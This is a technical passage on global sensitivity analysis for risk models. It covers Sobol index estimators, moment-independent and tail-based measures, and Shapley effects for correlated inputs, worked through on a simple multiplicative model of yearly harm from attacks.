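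In millions of dollars, the row above adds (21 − 1.4)² ÷ 2 = 192 to the sum for the success probability, but only 0.4 to the sum for harm and 0.2 to the sum for attempts.

The first-order index for input i compares the outputs from B and mixed table i, which have only that input in common. If the outputs tend to rise and fall together, that input must be the reason. *Good practice in sensitivity analysis for metrology* (Venton and Wright, 2024), a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, gives an efficient formula. It multiplies each output from B by the difference between the corresponding outputs from mixed table i and A, averages the products, and divides by the output variance.

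Statisticians have proposed many other formulas for the same quantities, and the choice matters when runs are scarce. Puy and colleagues compared eight estimators of the total-order index in about 18,000 simulated tests, randomly varying the test function, the number of inputs and the input distributions. Earlier comparisons had usually fixed these, so an estimator could perform best merely because the setup suited it. The tests had 3 to 100 inputs and roughly 10 to 1,000 runs each, and a program assembled the test functions from ten basic shapes.

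Jansen's estimator and three others ranked the inputs well, with a median correlation of about 0.9 between the estimated and true rankings. The other four had medians of about 0.35 or lower and sometimes reversed the true order. Two of these were earlier formulas by Saltelli, who co-wrote the comparison. Of the four that ranked inputs well, the one by Razavi and Gupta was much less reliable for the values of the indices. Jansen's estimator ranked inputs well with only 2 to 20 runs per input. The researchers computed the "true" indices with Jansen's own formula on a larger sample, which could have favored it slightly, but an estimator by Janon and Monod did about as well. Strongly skewed inputs made even the best estimators less accurate. This matters for risk models, whose inputs are often skewed, and in a heavy-tailed model like this one the sample variance is also unstable.

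A confidence interval shows how far an estimate might move with a different sample. The usual method is the bootstrap, which redraws N rows with replacement from the existing sample, recalculates the indices and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. This requires no new model runs. A large sample doesn't guarantee a narrow interval. The nanoparticle study used 140,000 runs, but the intervals for the logarithm of one output were still too wide to show which inputs mattered.

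Venton and Wright also recommend recalculating the indices as the sample grows and plotting them to see whether they settle. In their example, a model of heart signals with 14 inputs, the total-order indices settled reasonably well once the sample exceeded 700. They object to the common practice of changing negative estimates to 0 and estimates above 1 to 1. An estimate outside that range means that the sample is too small, and one such estimate can't predict where the index will settle. Jansen's estimator adds up squares, so it can't go negative, and a lack of negative values from it is no evidence of convergence.

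### Cheaper ways to get the indices

If a model is slow, the analyst can fit a surrogate, a fast approximation trained on a limited number of runs, and calculate the indices from it. The groundwater study used a sum of polynomials, whose coefficients give the Sobol indices directly. Its surrogate understated the output's standard deviation by 4.7% on the original scale and 2.6% on the log scale. Other surrogates include Gaussian processes and random forests. Venton and Wright point out that this approach measures the sensitivity of the surrogate, so the indices are only as accurate as the fit. If the surrogate smooths out a rare disaster, the indices would not show which inputs cause it.

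For a smooth model with very few inputs, a small grid of well-chosen points can be enough to estimate Sobol indices. Venton and Wright tested five polynomials in two inputs. They placed three points per input using a standard numerical integration rule, and the resulting nine runs matched a large Monte Carlo sample to two decimal places. When they used the ends and midpoint of each range instead, the first-order index for the most curved polynomial was 0.40 rather than 0.43.

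The Fourier amplitude sensitivity test, an older method, involves making each input oscillate at its own frequency and checking the output for those frequencies. Puy and colleagues report that its results depend on the frequencies chosen and that Monte Carlo methods and surrogates have mostly replaced it.

A newer method, from *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues, 2020), estimates the first-order index from ranks and needs only one ordinary sample. It sorts the runs by the value of input i, so that neighbouring runs have nearly the same value of that input and unrelated values of the others. Each pair of neighbours can then stand in for a row of B and its partner in mixed table i. Sorting the same runs by another input gives that input's index. With 33 inputs and 1,000 base samples, this takes 1,000 runs instead of 35,000, although the estimates may be less precise.

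Gamboa and colleagues found the method efficient for small samples. In a later version, Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2026) proved a central limit theorem for it, which gives a mathematical basis for confidence intervals. According to *A Martingale Approach To Fluctuations of Rank Estimators in Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), the method can also use runs made for another purpose, whereas the standard estimators typically require specific experimental designs. But first-order indices alone can't show that an input can safely be held at a fixed value.

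### How the input ranges determine the indices

Every index depends on the distributions the analyst assigns to the inputs. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (Newman, Naha and colleagues, 2025) calls the choice of ranges "particularly critical" for all the global methods it compares. Specifying only a range still assumes a distribution, because sampling evenly between two limits treats the input as uniformly distributed.

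Suppose that new evidence reduces the log standard deviation of the success probability from 1.5 to 0.5 and leaves its median at 0.001. The middle 90% of its values now spans a factor of about 5 instead of 140. Recalculating the dollar-scale indices gives:

| Input | First-order before | First-order after | Total-order before | Total-order after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
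| Harm per success | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Attempts per year | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

The first-order index for harm per success has risen ninefold and now ranks first, although nobody has learned anything more about that input. The index rose because it is a share of the total variance, which is now much smaller. The standard deviation of yearly harm has fallen from $33 million to about $4 million. Measured in squared dollars, the variance due to harm per success alone is only about a seventh of what it was. Comparing indices between two versions of a model can therefore mislead unless the analyst also reports the total variance.

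Narrowing an input's range usually lowers its own total-order index and raises the others'. *On the consistency of Sobol indices with respect to stochastic ordering* (2014) gives conditions that guarantee this and examples where it fails. In one example, the output is the product of e^(e^X1), e^X2 and e^X3, with all three inputs uniform between 0 and 1. The total-order index of X1 is about 0.65. Moving X1 to the slightly narrower range from 1 to 1.9 raises its index to about 0.90, because the function is far steeper there. Something similar could happen in a risk model when an expert panel becomes both more confident and more pessimistic about an input.

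*Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) observes that the indices may change with the input distributions while the relative importance of the inputs stays the same. In the product model, the narrower range changed both the indices and the relative importance of the inputs. When experts disagree about a range, it is safest to recalculate the indices with each plausible range and check whether the ranking changes.

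### How often published analyses fall short

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed how researchers carry out sensitivity analysis. They searched for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 about models, uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, took the 20 most cited in each of 19 subject areas and kept 280 after exclusions and overlaps. About 41% used a global method and 34% changed one input at a time. The rest used an unclear method or contained no sensitivity analysis. The share using global methods varied widely by subject. It was more than 70% in immunology and microbiology but only about 10% in pharmacology and toxicology.

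The reviewers counted an analysis as inadequate if it changed one input at a time in a nonlinear model. They found 57 such papers, and in another 125 they couldn't determine the method or whether the model was linear. The failure rate is 65% if all the unclear papers count as flawed, 37% if they are left out, and just over 20% if they count as adequate. Saltelli and colleagues suspect that ordinary practice is worse, because they chose highly cited papers.

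The lowest figure is the most reliable because it counts only papers in which the reviewers identified the problem. However, it counts papers that used unsuitable methods, and such methods can still give correct results. For example, the product model is nonlinear, but its tornado chart ranks the three inputs in the same order as the Sobol indices. The reviewers also acknowledge that treating global methods as the standard of good practice is their own judgment, because sensitivity analysis has no professional body to set a standard.

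Later surveys of single fields have found similar habits. Puy, Bacon and colleagues (2025), in *Socio-environmental modeling shows physics-like confidence*, examined 2,942 papers that used water models. Only a third mentioned uncertainty or sensitivity in the title, abstract or keywords, and 30% of those contained a technical sensitivity analysis in the main text. The researchers conclude that about 90% of the papers may have published numbers without a stringent analysis. That figure could be somewhat too high, because they didn't read the full text of papers that lacked those terms. The analyses they found varied a median of seven inputs, although two of the well-known models have 30 and 44.

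*Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* covers 131 papers that value flexible investments and mention sensitivity analysis in the title, abstract or keywords. Two thirds changed one input at a time, and only four used a global method. *A systematic review of mathematical models for soil-transmitted helminthiasis control strategies* covers 42 modelling studies of intestinal worm infections. Of these, 22 included a sensitivity analysis, and only four used a global method.

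Health economists run sensitivity analyses more often. *Health economic evaluation of health promotion and disease prevention in Germany* found that 117 of 123 model-based evaluations included one. Of those, 87% changed one input at a time and 47% ran a probabilistic analysis, which uses Monte Carlo sampling. A probabilistic analysis doesn't rank the inputs unless the analyst also relates the sampled inputs to the outputs. The rank-based estimator could do this with the runs the probabilistic studies already have.

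## Measures for heavy-tailed outputs

Every estimate of a Sobol index divides by the variance of the output across a sample of runs. If the output is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare values lie far above the typical ones, a handful of runs can determine that variance. The estimate then depends on whether the sample happened to include those rare values.

### When a few runs make up the variance

A sample of 10,000 runs of the product model has a 40% chance of missing all the very rare draws that account for half of the variance. A sample that misses them would, on average, have only about half the true variance. Bringing the standard error of the variance down to 10% would take about 130 million runs. Two analysts who start from different random numbers can therefore get very different indices from the same model, and may rank its inputs differently.

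Plischke (2013), in *Transformations and Invariance in Global Sensitivity Analysis*, demonstrated the problem with a similar model, e^(X1 + 2·X2), where both inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The true first-order indices are 0.012 and 0.364. His estimates did not settle as the sample grew, but they did once he took logarithms of the output. However, the log-scale indices are 0.2 and 0.8, and the analyst cannot work out the original indices from them.

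An output has infinite variance if doubling a large loss always makes it less than four times as rare. The sample variance then keeps growing as runs are added, and Sobol indices on the original scale are undefined.

Becker (2014), in *Improvement of the Reliability and Robustness of Variance-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, analyzes a model of a German repository for high-level nuclear waste. Only 491 of its 3,000 runs released any radiation, and the 25 highest accounted for half of the variance. Becker doubted that taking logarithms would help, because a logarithm can't handle zeros and gives a thousandfold change at a harmless dose as much weight as one near the legal limit. He instead tried transformations that shrink the highest doses but keep very low ones close to zero. For one stretch of the simulated future, the first-order index of the most important input, the volume of brine trapped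 in the salt, was below 0.04 on the original scale and between 0.32 and 0.44 after transformation.

Transforming the output made the results look clearer, but it didn't make them much more repeatable. Becker ran a second repository model on three separate samples, and the transformation brought the three sets of indices closer together only for the early period, when few runs gave any dose.

### Borgonovo's delta

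Borgonovo (2007), in *A New Uncertainty Importance Measure*, objected to variance on more basic grounds. Variance fully describes a decision maker's uncertainty only if the output follows a bell curve or the decision maker has a particular (quadratic) attitude to risk. He proposed comparing the output's whole distribution before and after learning an input:

δi = ½ × E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y|Xi)| dy ]

Here f(y) is the density of the output when every input is uncertain, and f(y|Xi) is its density once Xi is known. The integral is the area between the two curves, and the expectation averages that area over the possible values of Xi. The factor of 1/2 makes the result range from 0, when the input and output are independent, to 1. Specialists call delta moment-independent because it doesn't rely on the variance or any other single summary (a "moment") of the distribution.

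Half the area between two densities also equals the largest change in the probability of any set of outcomes. If the success probability in the product model were known to be 0.012, its 95th percentile, the chance that yearly harm lies between $3.1 million and $690 million would rise from 27% to 88%. This change of 61 percentage points is the largest for any set of outcomes. If the success probability were known to be 0.001, its median, the largest change would be 24 points. Averaging the largest change over all possible values of the success probability gives a delta of 0.39. The delta is 0.20 for harm per success and 0.09 for attempts.

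These figures are the same in dollars and in log dollars. Harm falls between $3.1 million and $690 million exactly when log harm falls between the logarithms of those two numbers, so the probability doesn't depend on the scale. The same holds for any monotone transformation, meaning one that preserves the order of the outputs. By contrast, the first-order Sobol index of the success probability more than doubled when the scale changed.

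Delta can also detect an input that a first-order index misses. Borgonovo tested it on the Ishigami function, a standard test case with three inputs. The third input changes the output's spread but not its average, so its estimated first-order index was 0.02, compared with a delta of 0.28. Delta also ranked the second input highest, whereas both Sobol indices ranked the first highest.

### Estimating delta from one sample

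The definition suggests an expensive procedure in which the analyst fixes an input at one value, runs the model many times to get a density, and repeats this for many values of every input. Borgonovo's first calculations used about 1,000 values with 1,000 runs each. Plischke, Borgonovo and Smith, in *Estimating Global Sensitivity Statistics from Given Data*, showed how to use a single Monte Carlo sample instead:

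1. Sort the runs by the value of one input and cut them into classes of nearly equal size.
2. Estimate the density of the output for the whole sample and for each class, using a smooth curve in place of a histogram.
3. Measure the area between each class's curve and the overall curve.
4. Average the areas, weighting each class by its number of runs, and halve the result.

The same runs can be used for every input, as with the rank-based estimator of Sobol indices. The researchers found that using more than 50 classes made almost no difference to accuracy, and they proved that the estimate converges to the true delta as the sample grows and the classes become finer.

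In small samples the estimate of delta tends to be too high, because random differences between the curves can only add area. Suppose, as a simplification, that the analyst records only whether each output is above or below the median, and groups the runs by input value into classes of 20. An input with no effect would still score about 0.09, which is the true delta of attempts in the product model.

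Plischke and colleagues suggest correcting the bias either by ignoring any class whose distribution doesn't differ significantly from the overall one, or by estimating the bias with the bootstrap and subtracting it. An analyst can also add a dummy input that the model never uses and check its score. For very small samples, *Bayesian estimation of probabilistic sensitivity measures* (2019) proposes filling out each class with synthetic outputs from a statistical model.

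The single-sample method made delta practical for a NASA lunar-mission model with 872 uncertain inputs. Plischke and colleagues used 65,536 runs, compared with the roughly 230 million that the original procedure would have needed. Processing the runs took about ten minutes on a personal computer. Among six inputs they examined closely, about 1,000 runs were enough to separate the three influential ones from the rest.

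Delta can be hard to estimate despite its invariance. When Plischke applied the method to the untransformed output of his exponential model, the density curves were so poor that the estimate failed. The remedy is to take logarithms first, which is legitimate because the true delta is the same on both scales. Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues found in *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments* (2014) that transformations could make estimates converge when they otherwise could not, but warned that the results might mislead for measures without this invariance.

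### Cumulative curves, kernels and optimal transport

Several newer measures avoid estimating densities. A cumulative distribution gives the probability that the output is at or below each value, and an analyst can compute it directly from the sorted runs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between two such curves. In a risk model, this gap is the largest change in the chance of exceeding any single threshold, which is easier to explain than an area between densities.

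The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance can also be much smaller than the change that delta measures. If the success probability turned out to be 0.001, very low and very high harm would both become less likely. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would be 12 points instead of 24, because a single threshold captures only one side of the change. The Kuiper distance adds the largest gaps in each direction, which gives the full 24. Plischke and Borgonovo (2020), in *Fighting the Curse of Sparsity*, showed that the Kuiper distance equals delta if the output's distribution has a single peak both before and after the input is learned. They also devised a way to estimate delta from cumulative curves and tested it on a model with 30,000 inputs.

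The PAWN index takes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance for each value of an input and summarises the results by their mean, median or maximum. Venton and Wright caution that this choice of summary statistic makes published values hard to compare. They also report that specialists in Sobol indices showed that poorly chosen settings could bias PAWN, and that its developers replied that a user who understood the method would be unlikely to choose those settings. Even so, readers of a PAWN result need to know which settings were used.

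Kernel methods, such as the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, check whether runs with similar values of an input also have similar outputs. The result depends on the function the analyst chooses to define "similar". These methods need no extra model runs, but they usually compare every pair of runs, and a sample of 65,536 runs has about two billion pairs.

Optimal transport measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Delta counts only how much probability moves, so it treats a shift from $1 million to $2 million like a shift from $1 million to $1 billion if the curves don't overlap. A common transport index averages the squared distance and divides by twice the output variance, so that it also runs from 0 to 1. For the product model it can be calculated exactly:

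| Input | Delta, either scale | Transport index, dollars | Transport index, log dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Harm per success | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Attempts per year | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The transport index accounts for the size of losses, but it depends on the scale used to measure them. When losses are measured in dollars, it also depends on the same unstable variance as the Sobol indices.

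Delta is still used alongside these alternatives, including in some models of AI cyber risk. *Bayesian inference of numerical modeling-based morphodynamics* (2025) applied it to a simulated dam-break flood over a loose riverbed, using the free SALib library. One reason for choosing delta was that nonlinear effects in such models may be confined to a small part of the input space, and their influence on the output is hard to express through variance.

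### Objections to delta

The deltas of separate inputs don't add up to 1, and neither do Sobol's total-order indices. In the product model the deltas add up to 0.68. In a nuclear risk model with seven inputs, Borgonovo found a total of 0.99, which fell to 0.86 when he widened the input distributions. A manager therefore can't use deltas as shares for dividing a research budget in proportion to importance, though defenders of delta say it was never meant for that. The delta of all the inputs together is always 1, so Plischke and colleagues interpret a single delta as the distance toward certainty we can expect to move by learning that input.

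Like Sobol indices, delta also doesn't show direction, so an input that raises harm can have the same value as one that lowers it. The single-sample method partly addresses this without extra model runs, since plotting the density for each class shows which way the output moves.

Decision makers may also find delta hard to interpret because it is half an average area between curves. Expressing it in percentage points helps, although the set of outcomes whose probability changes most differs from one input value to the next. Analysts can also disagree about delta's basic assumptions. *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024) lists independent inputs among them, but Borgonovo deliberately defined delta to work for correlated inputs too.

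The choice between delta and variance matters more in some models than in others. In the NASA model, the rank correlation between delta and the first-order index was 0.86, and the rankings differed mostly for unimportant inputs. In Borgonovo's nuclear model, the two approaches ranked the same input as least important but different inputs as most important.

For catastrophic risks, delta has a more serious limitation. Because of its invariance, it can rank the main cause of the worst outcomes last. Suppose the product model again includes a multiplier that has a 1% chance of being 100 and is otherwise 1. The multiplier's total-order index in dollars is 0.96, but its delta is only about 0.015, far below those of the other three inputs. Its delta is low because 99% of the time, learning the multiplier's value would barely change the output distribution. Yet the multiplier equals 100 in about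 91% of the draws that exceed $1 billion. Delta is still suitable for finding which input would most change someone's overall beliefs about harm.

### The chance of exceeding a threshold

An analyst who cares about the worst outcomes can analyse them directly. The simplest method is to choose a threshold and ask how learning each input would change the chance of exceeding it. In the original product model, yearly harm has a 1% chance of exceeding $78 million. Learning one input would change that chance as follows:

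| Input learned | Chance if it is at its median | Chance if it is at its 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 0.005% | 4.6% |
| Harm per success | 0.3% | 4.3% |
| Attempts per year | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Learning that the success probability is high and learning that harm per success is high would be almost equally alarming. Learning that the success probability is low would be far more reassuring than learning that harm per success is low, because the other two inputs would then rarely be large enough to push harm past the threshold.

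*Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) uses delta for both target and conditional sensitivity analysis and estimates the two measures together. In the target version, delta is the average change in the probability of exceeding the threshold.

### What a bad outcome looks like in the product model

Another approach starts from a bad outcome and asks which input values typically produced it. The 99th percentile of yearly harm is about 78 times the median. Because the logarithms of the inputs add up, each input typically accounts for a part of the logarithm of 78 equal to its share of the log variance. Those shares are 64%, 29% and 7%, which gives:

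| Input | Typical multiple of its own median | Percentile of its own distribution | Middle 90% of multiples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 16 | 97th | 3.8 to 72 |
| Harm per success | 3.5 | 89th | 0.9 to 14 |
| Attempts per year | 1.4 | 73rd | 0.6 to 3.0 |

The three typical multiples, before rounding, multiply to 78. A one-in-a-hundred outcome typically combines a very high success probability with fairly high harm and a slightly raised number of attempts, and none of these inputs has to reach its own 99th percentile. In about a quarter of such outcomes, the number of attempts is below its median, so a warning system triggered only by a surge in attempts would miss many of the worst cases.

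### Quantiles and expected shortfall

A quantile, such as the 99th percentile, is the value that the output stays below with a given probability. Quantile-based sensitivity measures can distinguish inputs that variance and delta treat as equal. *Quantile based global sensitivity measures* (2016) considers the model x1 − x2 + x3 − x4, whose inputs all have the same distribution, with a minimum of zero and a long upper tail. Each input has a Sobol index of 0.25 and a delta of 0.197, but a very high output needs a large x1 or x3, since x2 and x4 can only lower it.

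Expected shortfall is the average output beyond a quantile. For the worst 1% of draws in the product model, it is about $187 million, and those draws contribute almost a third of the overall mean. Expected shortfall is finite whenever the mean is finite, even if the variance is infinite. It is also much easier to estimate than the variance here. With 10,000 runs, its standard error is about 15% of its value, whereas the standard error of the variance is more than ten times the variance.

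Tsanakas and Millossovich (2016), in *Sensitivity analysis using risk measures*, calculate how fast a tail measure such as expected shortfall changes when every value of an input rises by the same small percentage. For expected shortfall in the worst 1% of cases, the formula is

sensitivity to Xi = E[ Xi × ∂Y/∂Xi | Y is in its worst 1% ]

The derivative is local, but the formula averages it over all the bad outcomes. In the product model, Xi × ∂Y/∂Xi equals Y for every input, so all three sensitivities are $187 million. The elasticities were equal for the same reason.

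To break the tie, the method splits each sensitivity into a part due to the input's mean and a part due to its deviations from that mean. The second part approximates the benefit of reducing uncertainty about the input. Moving every value of the success probability 1% of the way toward its mean would lower expected shortfall by about 0.85%. The same change to harm per success would lower it by 0.50%, and to attempts by 0.14%. These figures aren't shares either. Tsanakas and Millossovich say they don't require additivity because they aim to rank the inputs.

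The split changed the ranking in the paper's example, an insurer with two lines of business whose claims both rise with inflation. Inflation had the highest total sensitivity for expected shortfall in the worst 5% of cases, but almost none of that sensitivity came from uncertainty about inflation. The deviation part was largest for the more volatile line of business. The results also depend on how each input is expressed, because replacing an input with, say, its logarithm generally changes its sensitivity.

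Looking only at the tail can hide an input that matters elsewhere. The insurer had bought cover for losses between two limits, and expected shortfall had zero sensitivity to the lower limit because the worst losses used up the cover. A measure that also gave weight to milder outcomes detected the limit's effect. Tsanakas and Millossovich therefore recommend plotting the sensitivity at every quantile rather than relying on one, because the ranking of inputs can change with the level chosen.

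An analyst who has only a sample of runs and no formula for the model has to estimate the derivatives from a fitted surface, which is least reliable where runs are scarce. For this reason, Tsanakas and Millossovich excluded the 30 highest of their 20,000 outputs from the fit. In a model as heavy-tailed as the product model, the 30 highest outputs in a sample of that size would typically account for most of the sample variance.

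## Shapley effects for correlated inputs

The product model has so far treated its three inputs as independent, but the inputs to real risk models are often correlated. This can happen because one person estimates several of them. An expert who thinks highly of defenders will probably give both a low success probability and a low harm per success, and if that opinion is wrong, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction. Inputs can also be correlated because the same real-world factor affects them. A tool that finds software flaws quickly could help attackers break into more networks and do more damage once inside.

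Correlation differs from interaction, as Razavi and colleagues point out, because it is a property of the inputs and does not depend on the model. The product model has no interactions on the log scale, so it shows the effect of correlation alone.

Suppose the logarithms of the success probability and harm per success have a correlation of 0.5. Each input's distribution stays the same, and median yearly harm is still $1 million. But high success probabilities now tend to come with high harm per success, so the mean rises from $5.75 million to about $12.2 million. The middle 90% of yearly harm spans a factor of about 1,600, up from about 470.

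### What goes wrong with Sobol indices

On the log scale, the variances are 2.25 for the success probability, 1.0 for harm per success and 0.25 for attempts. The correlation adds twice the covariance, which is 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 1.5, so the total variance is 5.0.

Learning the success probability now also provides information about harm. Each one-unit increase in the log success probability raises the expected log harm per success by 0.5 × 1.0 ÷ 1.5 = 1/3, and so raises the expected log yearly harm by 4/3. This explains a variance of (4/3)² × 2.25 = 4.0, so the first-order index is 4.0 ÷ 5.0 = 0.80. Likewise, each one-unit increase in log harm per success raises the expected log success probability by 0.75, and so raises the expected log yearly harm by 1.75. This explains a variance of 1.75² × 1.0 = 3.06, so the index is 0.61. Attempts are still independent, so their index is 0.25 ÷ 5.0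 = 0.05.

The total-order index of the success probability is the share of the total variance that remains when the other two inputs are known. Knowing harm per success removes a quarter (0.5²) of the variance of the log success probability, which leaves 0.75 × 2.25 = 1.69, or 0.34 of the total. The same calculation for harm per success gives 0.75 × 1.0 = 0.75, or 0.15 of the total. The index for attempts is again 0.05.

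The first-order indices add up to 1.46 and the total-order indices to 0.54. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) explains that with independent inputs, the first sum can't exceed 1 and the second can't fall below it. Here the two correlated inputs share information, which the first-order indices count twice and the total-order indices leave out.

Each index still measures what it is defined to measure, so learning the true success probability would remove 80% of the log variance on average. However, the usual rule of fixing inputs with low total-order indices can fail badly. If the correlation were 0.99, the success probability and harm per success would both have total-order indices below 0.01, because each almost determines the other. An analyst who fixed both because their indices were low would remove 96% of the variance.

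Checking the sums won't reliably reveal the problem. On the log scale, where the model has no interactions, a correlation of −0.5 (perhaps because the most valuable targets are the best defended) gives sums of 0.66 and 1.34, which look like the result of interactions. In dollars, where the model has strong interactions, a correlation of +0.5 gives sums of 0.50 and 1.57, which look normal for such a model.

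Statisticians have tried to extend the variance decomposition to correlated inputs, but the decomposition is then no longer unique, according to *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022). Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, criticise one well-known extension because its conditions exclude even correlated normal distributions. That extension can also give an input negative importance, which would rank it below an input the model does not use.

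### Dividing the variance with the Shapley rule

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides what a team earns among the team's members. Lloyd Shapley proposed four conditions for a fair division in 1953:

- The shares add up to the team's total.
- Two members who would add the same amount to every possible group get equal shares.
- A member who would add nothing to any group gets nothing.
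- If the team plays two games, each member's share of the combined earnings is the sum of the shares from the separate games.

Shapley proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. Under this rule, each member's share is the increase in earnings when they join, averaged over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time.

Owen, a statistician at Stanford, applied the rule to sensitivity analysis in *Sobol' indices and Shapley value* (2014). The inputs are the members, and a group of inputs u "earns" the share of variance that it explains:

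v(u) = Var(E[Y|inputs in u]) ÷ Var(Y)

With k inputs, the Shapley effect of Xi is

Shi = sum over groups u without Xi of [ |u|! × (k − |u| − 1)! ÷ k! ] × [ v(u and Xi) − v(u) ]

where |u| is the number of inputs in the group. The factor in front is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in u come before Xi. Adding an input never reduces the variance explained, so a Shapley effect can't be negative.

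Owen showed that, for independent inputs, the formula divides each interaction equally among the inputs involved. In the original product model on the dollar scale, the success probability has a Shapley effect of 0.57, which is the sum of its first-order index (0.264), half of its interaction with harm (0.227), half of its interaction with attempts (0.038) and a third of the three-way interaction (0.043). Harm has an effect of 0.33 and attempts 0.10. Each effect lies between the input's first-order and total-order indices, as it always does when inputs are independent.

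Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, gave the measure its name and recommended it for dependent inputs. In the correlated product model on the log scale, the three inputs can become known in six orders. Attempts always add 0.25 to the explained variance, so all that matters is which of the other two comes first:

| Order | Added by success probability | Added by harm per success | Added by attempts |
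|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability before harm (3 orders) | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Harm before success probability (3 orders) | 1.69 | 3.06 | 0.25 |
| Average | 2.84 | 1.91 | 0.25 |

Dividing the averages by 5.0 gives the Shapley effects:

| Input | First-order | Total-order | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Harm per success | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
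| Attempts per year | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 1.46 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

Without the correlation, the log-scale shares were 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. The correlation raises the share of harm per success, which now gets credit for half the information it shares with the more uncertain success probability.

The Shapley effects in this table still lie between the two Sobol indices, although the order of the indices has reversed. When inputs are correlated, a Shapley effect can fall outside that range. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, give the example X1 + X2·X3, in which X1 and X3 are correlated. With all three variances equal to 1 and a correlation between about 0.66 and 0.77, the Shapley effect of X3 is larger than both of its Sobol indices.

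The first-order index is still better for deciding which input to learn first. Learning the success probability would remove 80% of the log variance, though its Shapley effect is 57%. A Shapley effect also doesn't show whether an input's share comes from the input alone, from interactions or from correlation. Rabitti and Borgonovo's *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification* therefore extends the method to measure interactions.

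### Estimating Shapley effects

Exact enumeration requires the explained variance of every group of inputs. Three inputs form only seven groups, but 33 form about 8.6 billion. Song and colleagues proposed an algorithm that goes through every order of the inputs. At each step it fixes the inputs that are already known, redraws the others from their distribution given those values, and measures how much the output still varies. The number of model runs is

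Nv + k! × (k − 1) × No × Ni

where Nv is the number of runs used to estimate the total variance, No is the number of sets of fixed values tried at each step, and Ni is the number of redraws for each set. Iooss and Prieur used 730,000 runs for a test function with three inputs. With 11 inputs there are already almost 40 million orders.

The alternative is to sample m orders at random. Song and colleagues recommend one set of fixed values and three redraws per step, which reduces the number of runs to Nv + 3m(k − 1). With 33 inputs, 10,000 random orders and 10,000 runs for the total variance, that comes to 970,000 runs. At five minutes each, they would take more than nine years, compared with about four months for the Sobol analysis of a model that size.

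A slow model therefore usually needs a surrogate. Iooss and Prieur studied a simulation of ultrasonic weld inspection with 11 inputs, seven of which described the direction of the metal's grain in different regions of the weld. Engineers estimated the correlations between these directions from the physics of welding. The researchers ran the simulation 500 times, fitted a Gaussian process that captured 87% of the variation in its output, and evaluated this surrogate about 300,000 times. Two grain directions had Shapley effects above 0.20. Three elastic coefficients each had an effect below 0.03, and fixing all three lowered the surrogate's variance by 5.3%, close to their combined Shapley effect of about 6%.

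An earlier study of the same weld assumed independent inputs and listed one of those three coefficients as influential. The two studies also used different surrogates, so the correlations may not fully explain the difference in results.

Redrawing some inputs while holding others fixed also requires knowing their joint distribution. This is simple for correlated normal inputs, but an analyst may have only a table of past runs. *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects* (2018) gives a nearest-neighbour method for this case. To estimate the output's variance with certain inputs fixed, the analyst picks a run, finds the runs with the most similar values of those inputs, and calculates the variance of their outputs. The method needs no new model runs, but the number of groups of inputs still doubles with each added input. In a model with many inputs, even the nearest runs may not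 be very similar.

### Credit for an input the model never uses

Suppose an analyst adds an index of attackers' skill to the original product model's spreadsheet. The formula for yearly harm doesn't use the index, but the index has a correlation of 0.8 with the log success probability. On the log scale, the Shapley effects are now 0.44 for the success probability, 0.29 for harm per success, 0.21 for the index and 0.07 for attempts, so the unused index has three times the share of an input that the formula uses.

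Iooss and Prieur give the general result for a model whose output is X1. If X2 has a correlation of ρ with X1, the Shapley effect of X2 is ρ²/2, even though X2 doesn't appear in the formula. Shapley's third condition doesn't prevent this, because X2 adds information to a group that lacks X1. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, report that specialists call this "Shapley's joke".

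The ranking can therefore depend on which columns the analyst includes. Adding two exact copies of the success probability would split its share of 0.64 into three shares of about 0.21, and harm per success would then rank first.

Owen and Prieur defend equal shares for inputs that determine each other. If X1 is always a million times X2, the output is a function of either one alone, and there is no good reason in the formula to credit one over the other. A similar defence applies to the skill index, because learning its value would remove 41% of the log variance. That would be useful to an agency that can measure attackers' skill but can't observe their success rate.

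The objection does hold for anyone who wants to know how the model works or which input to change. Changing the skill index in the spreadsheet would not change the estimate. A Shapley effect near zero is good evidence that an analyst can fix an input at a constant value, as Iooss and Prieur argue, but a large one doesn't show that the model uses the input.

Herin and colleagues propose proportional marginal effects, which also add up to 1 but give nothing to unused inputs. They start from total-order indices, which are zero for any input that the output doesn't need once the others are known. In the correlated product model, the success probability and harm per success together explain 0.95 of the log variance, and the method divides this in proportion to their total-order indices of 0.3375 and 0.15:

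success probability: 0.95 × 0.3375 ÷ (0.3375 + 0.15) = 0.66

harm per success: 0.95 × 0.15 ÷ (0.3375 + 0.15) = 0.29

The unused skill index would get zero, the success probability would get back its full 0.64, and attempts would keep their 0.05. In larger models, the method averages over orders as the Shapley rule does, but with unequal weights.

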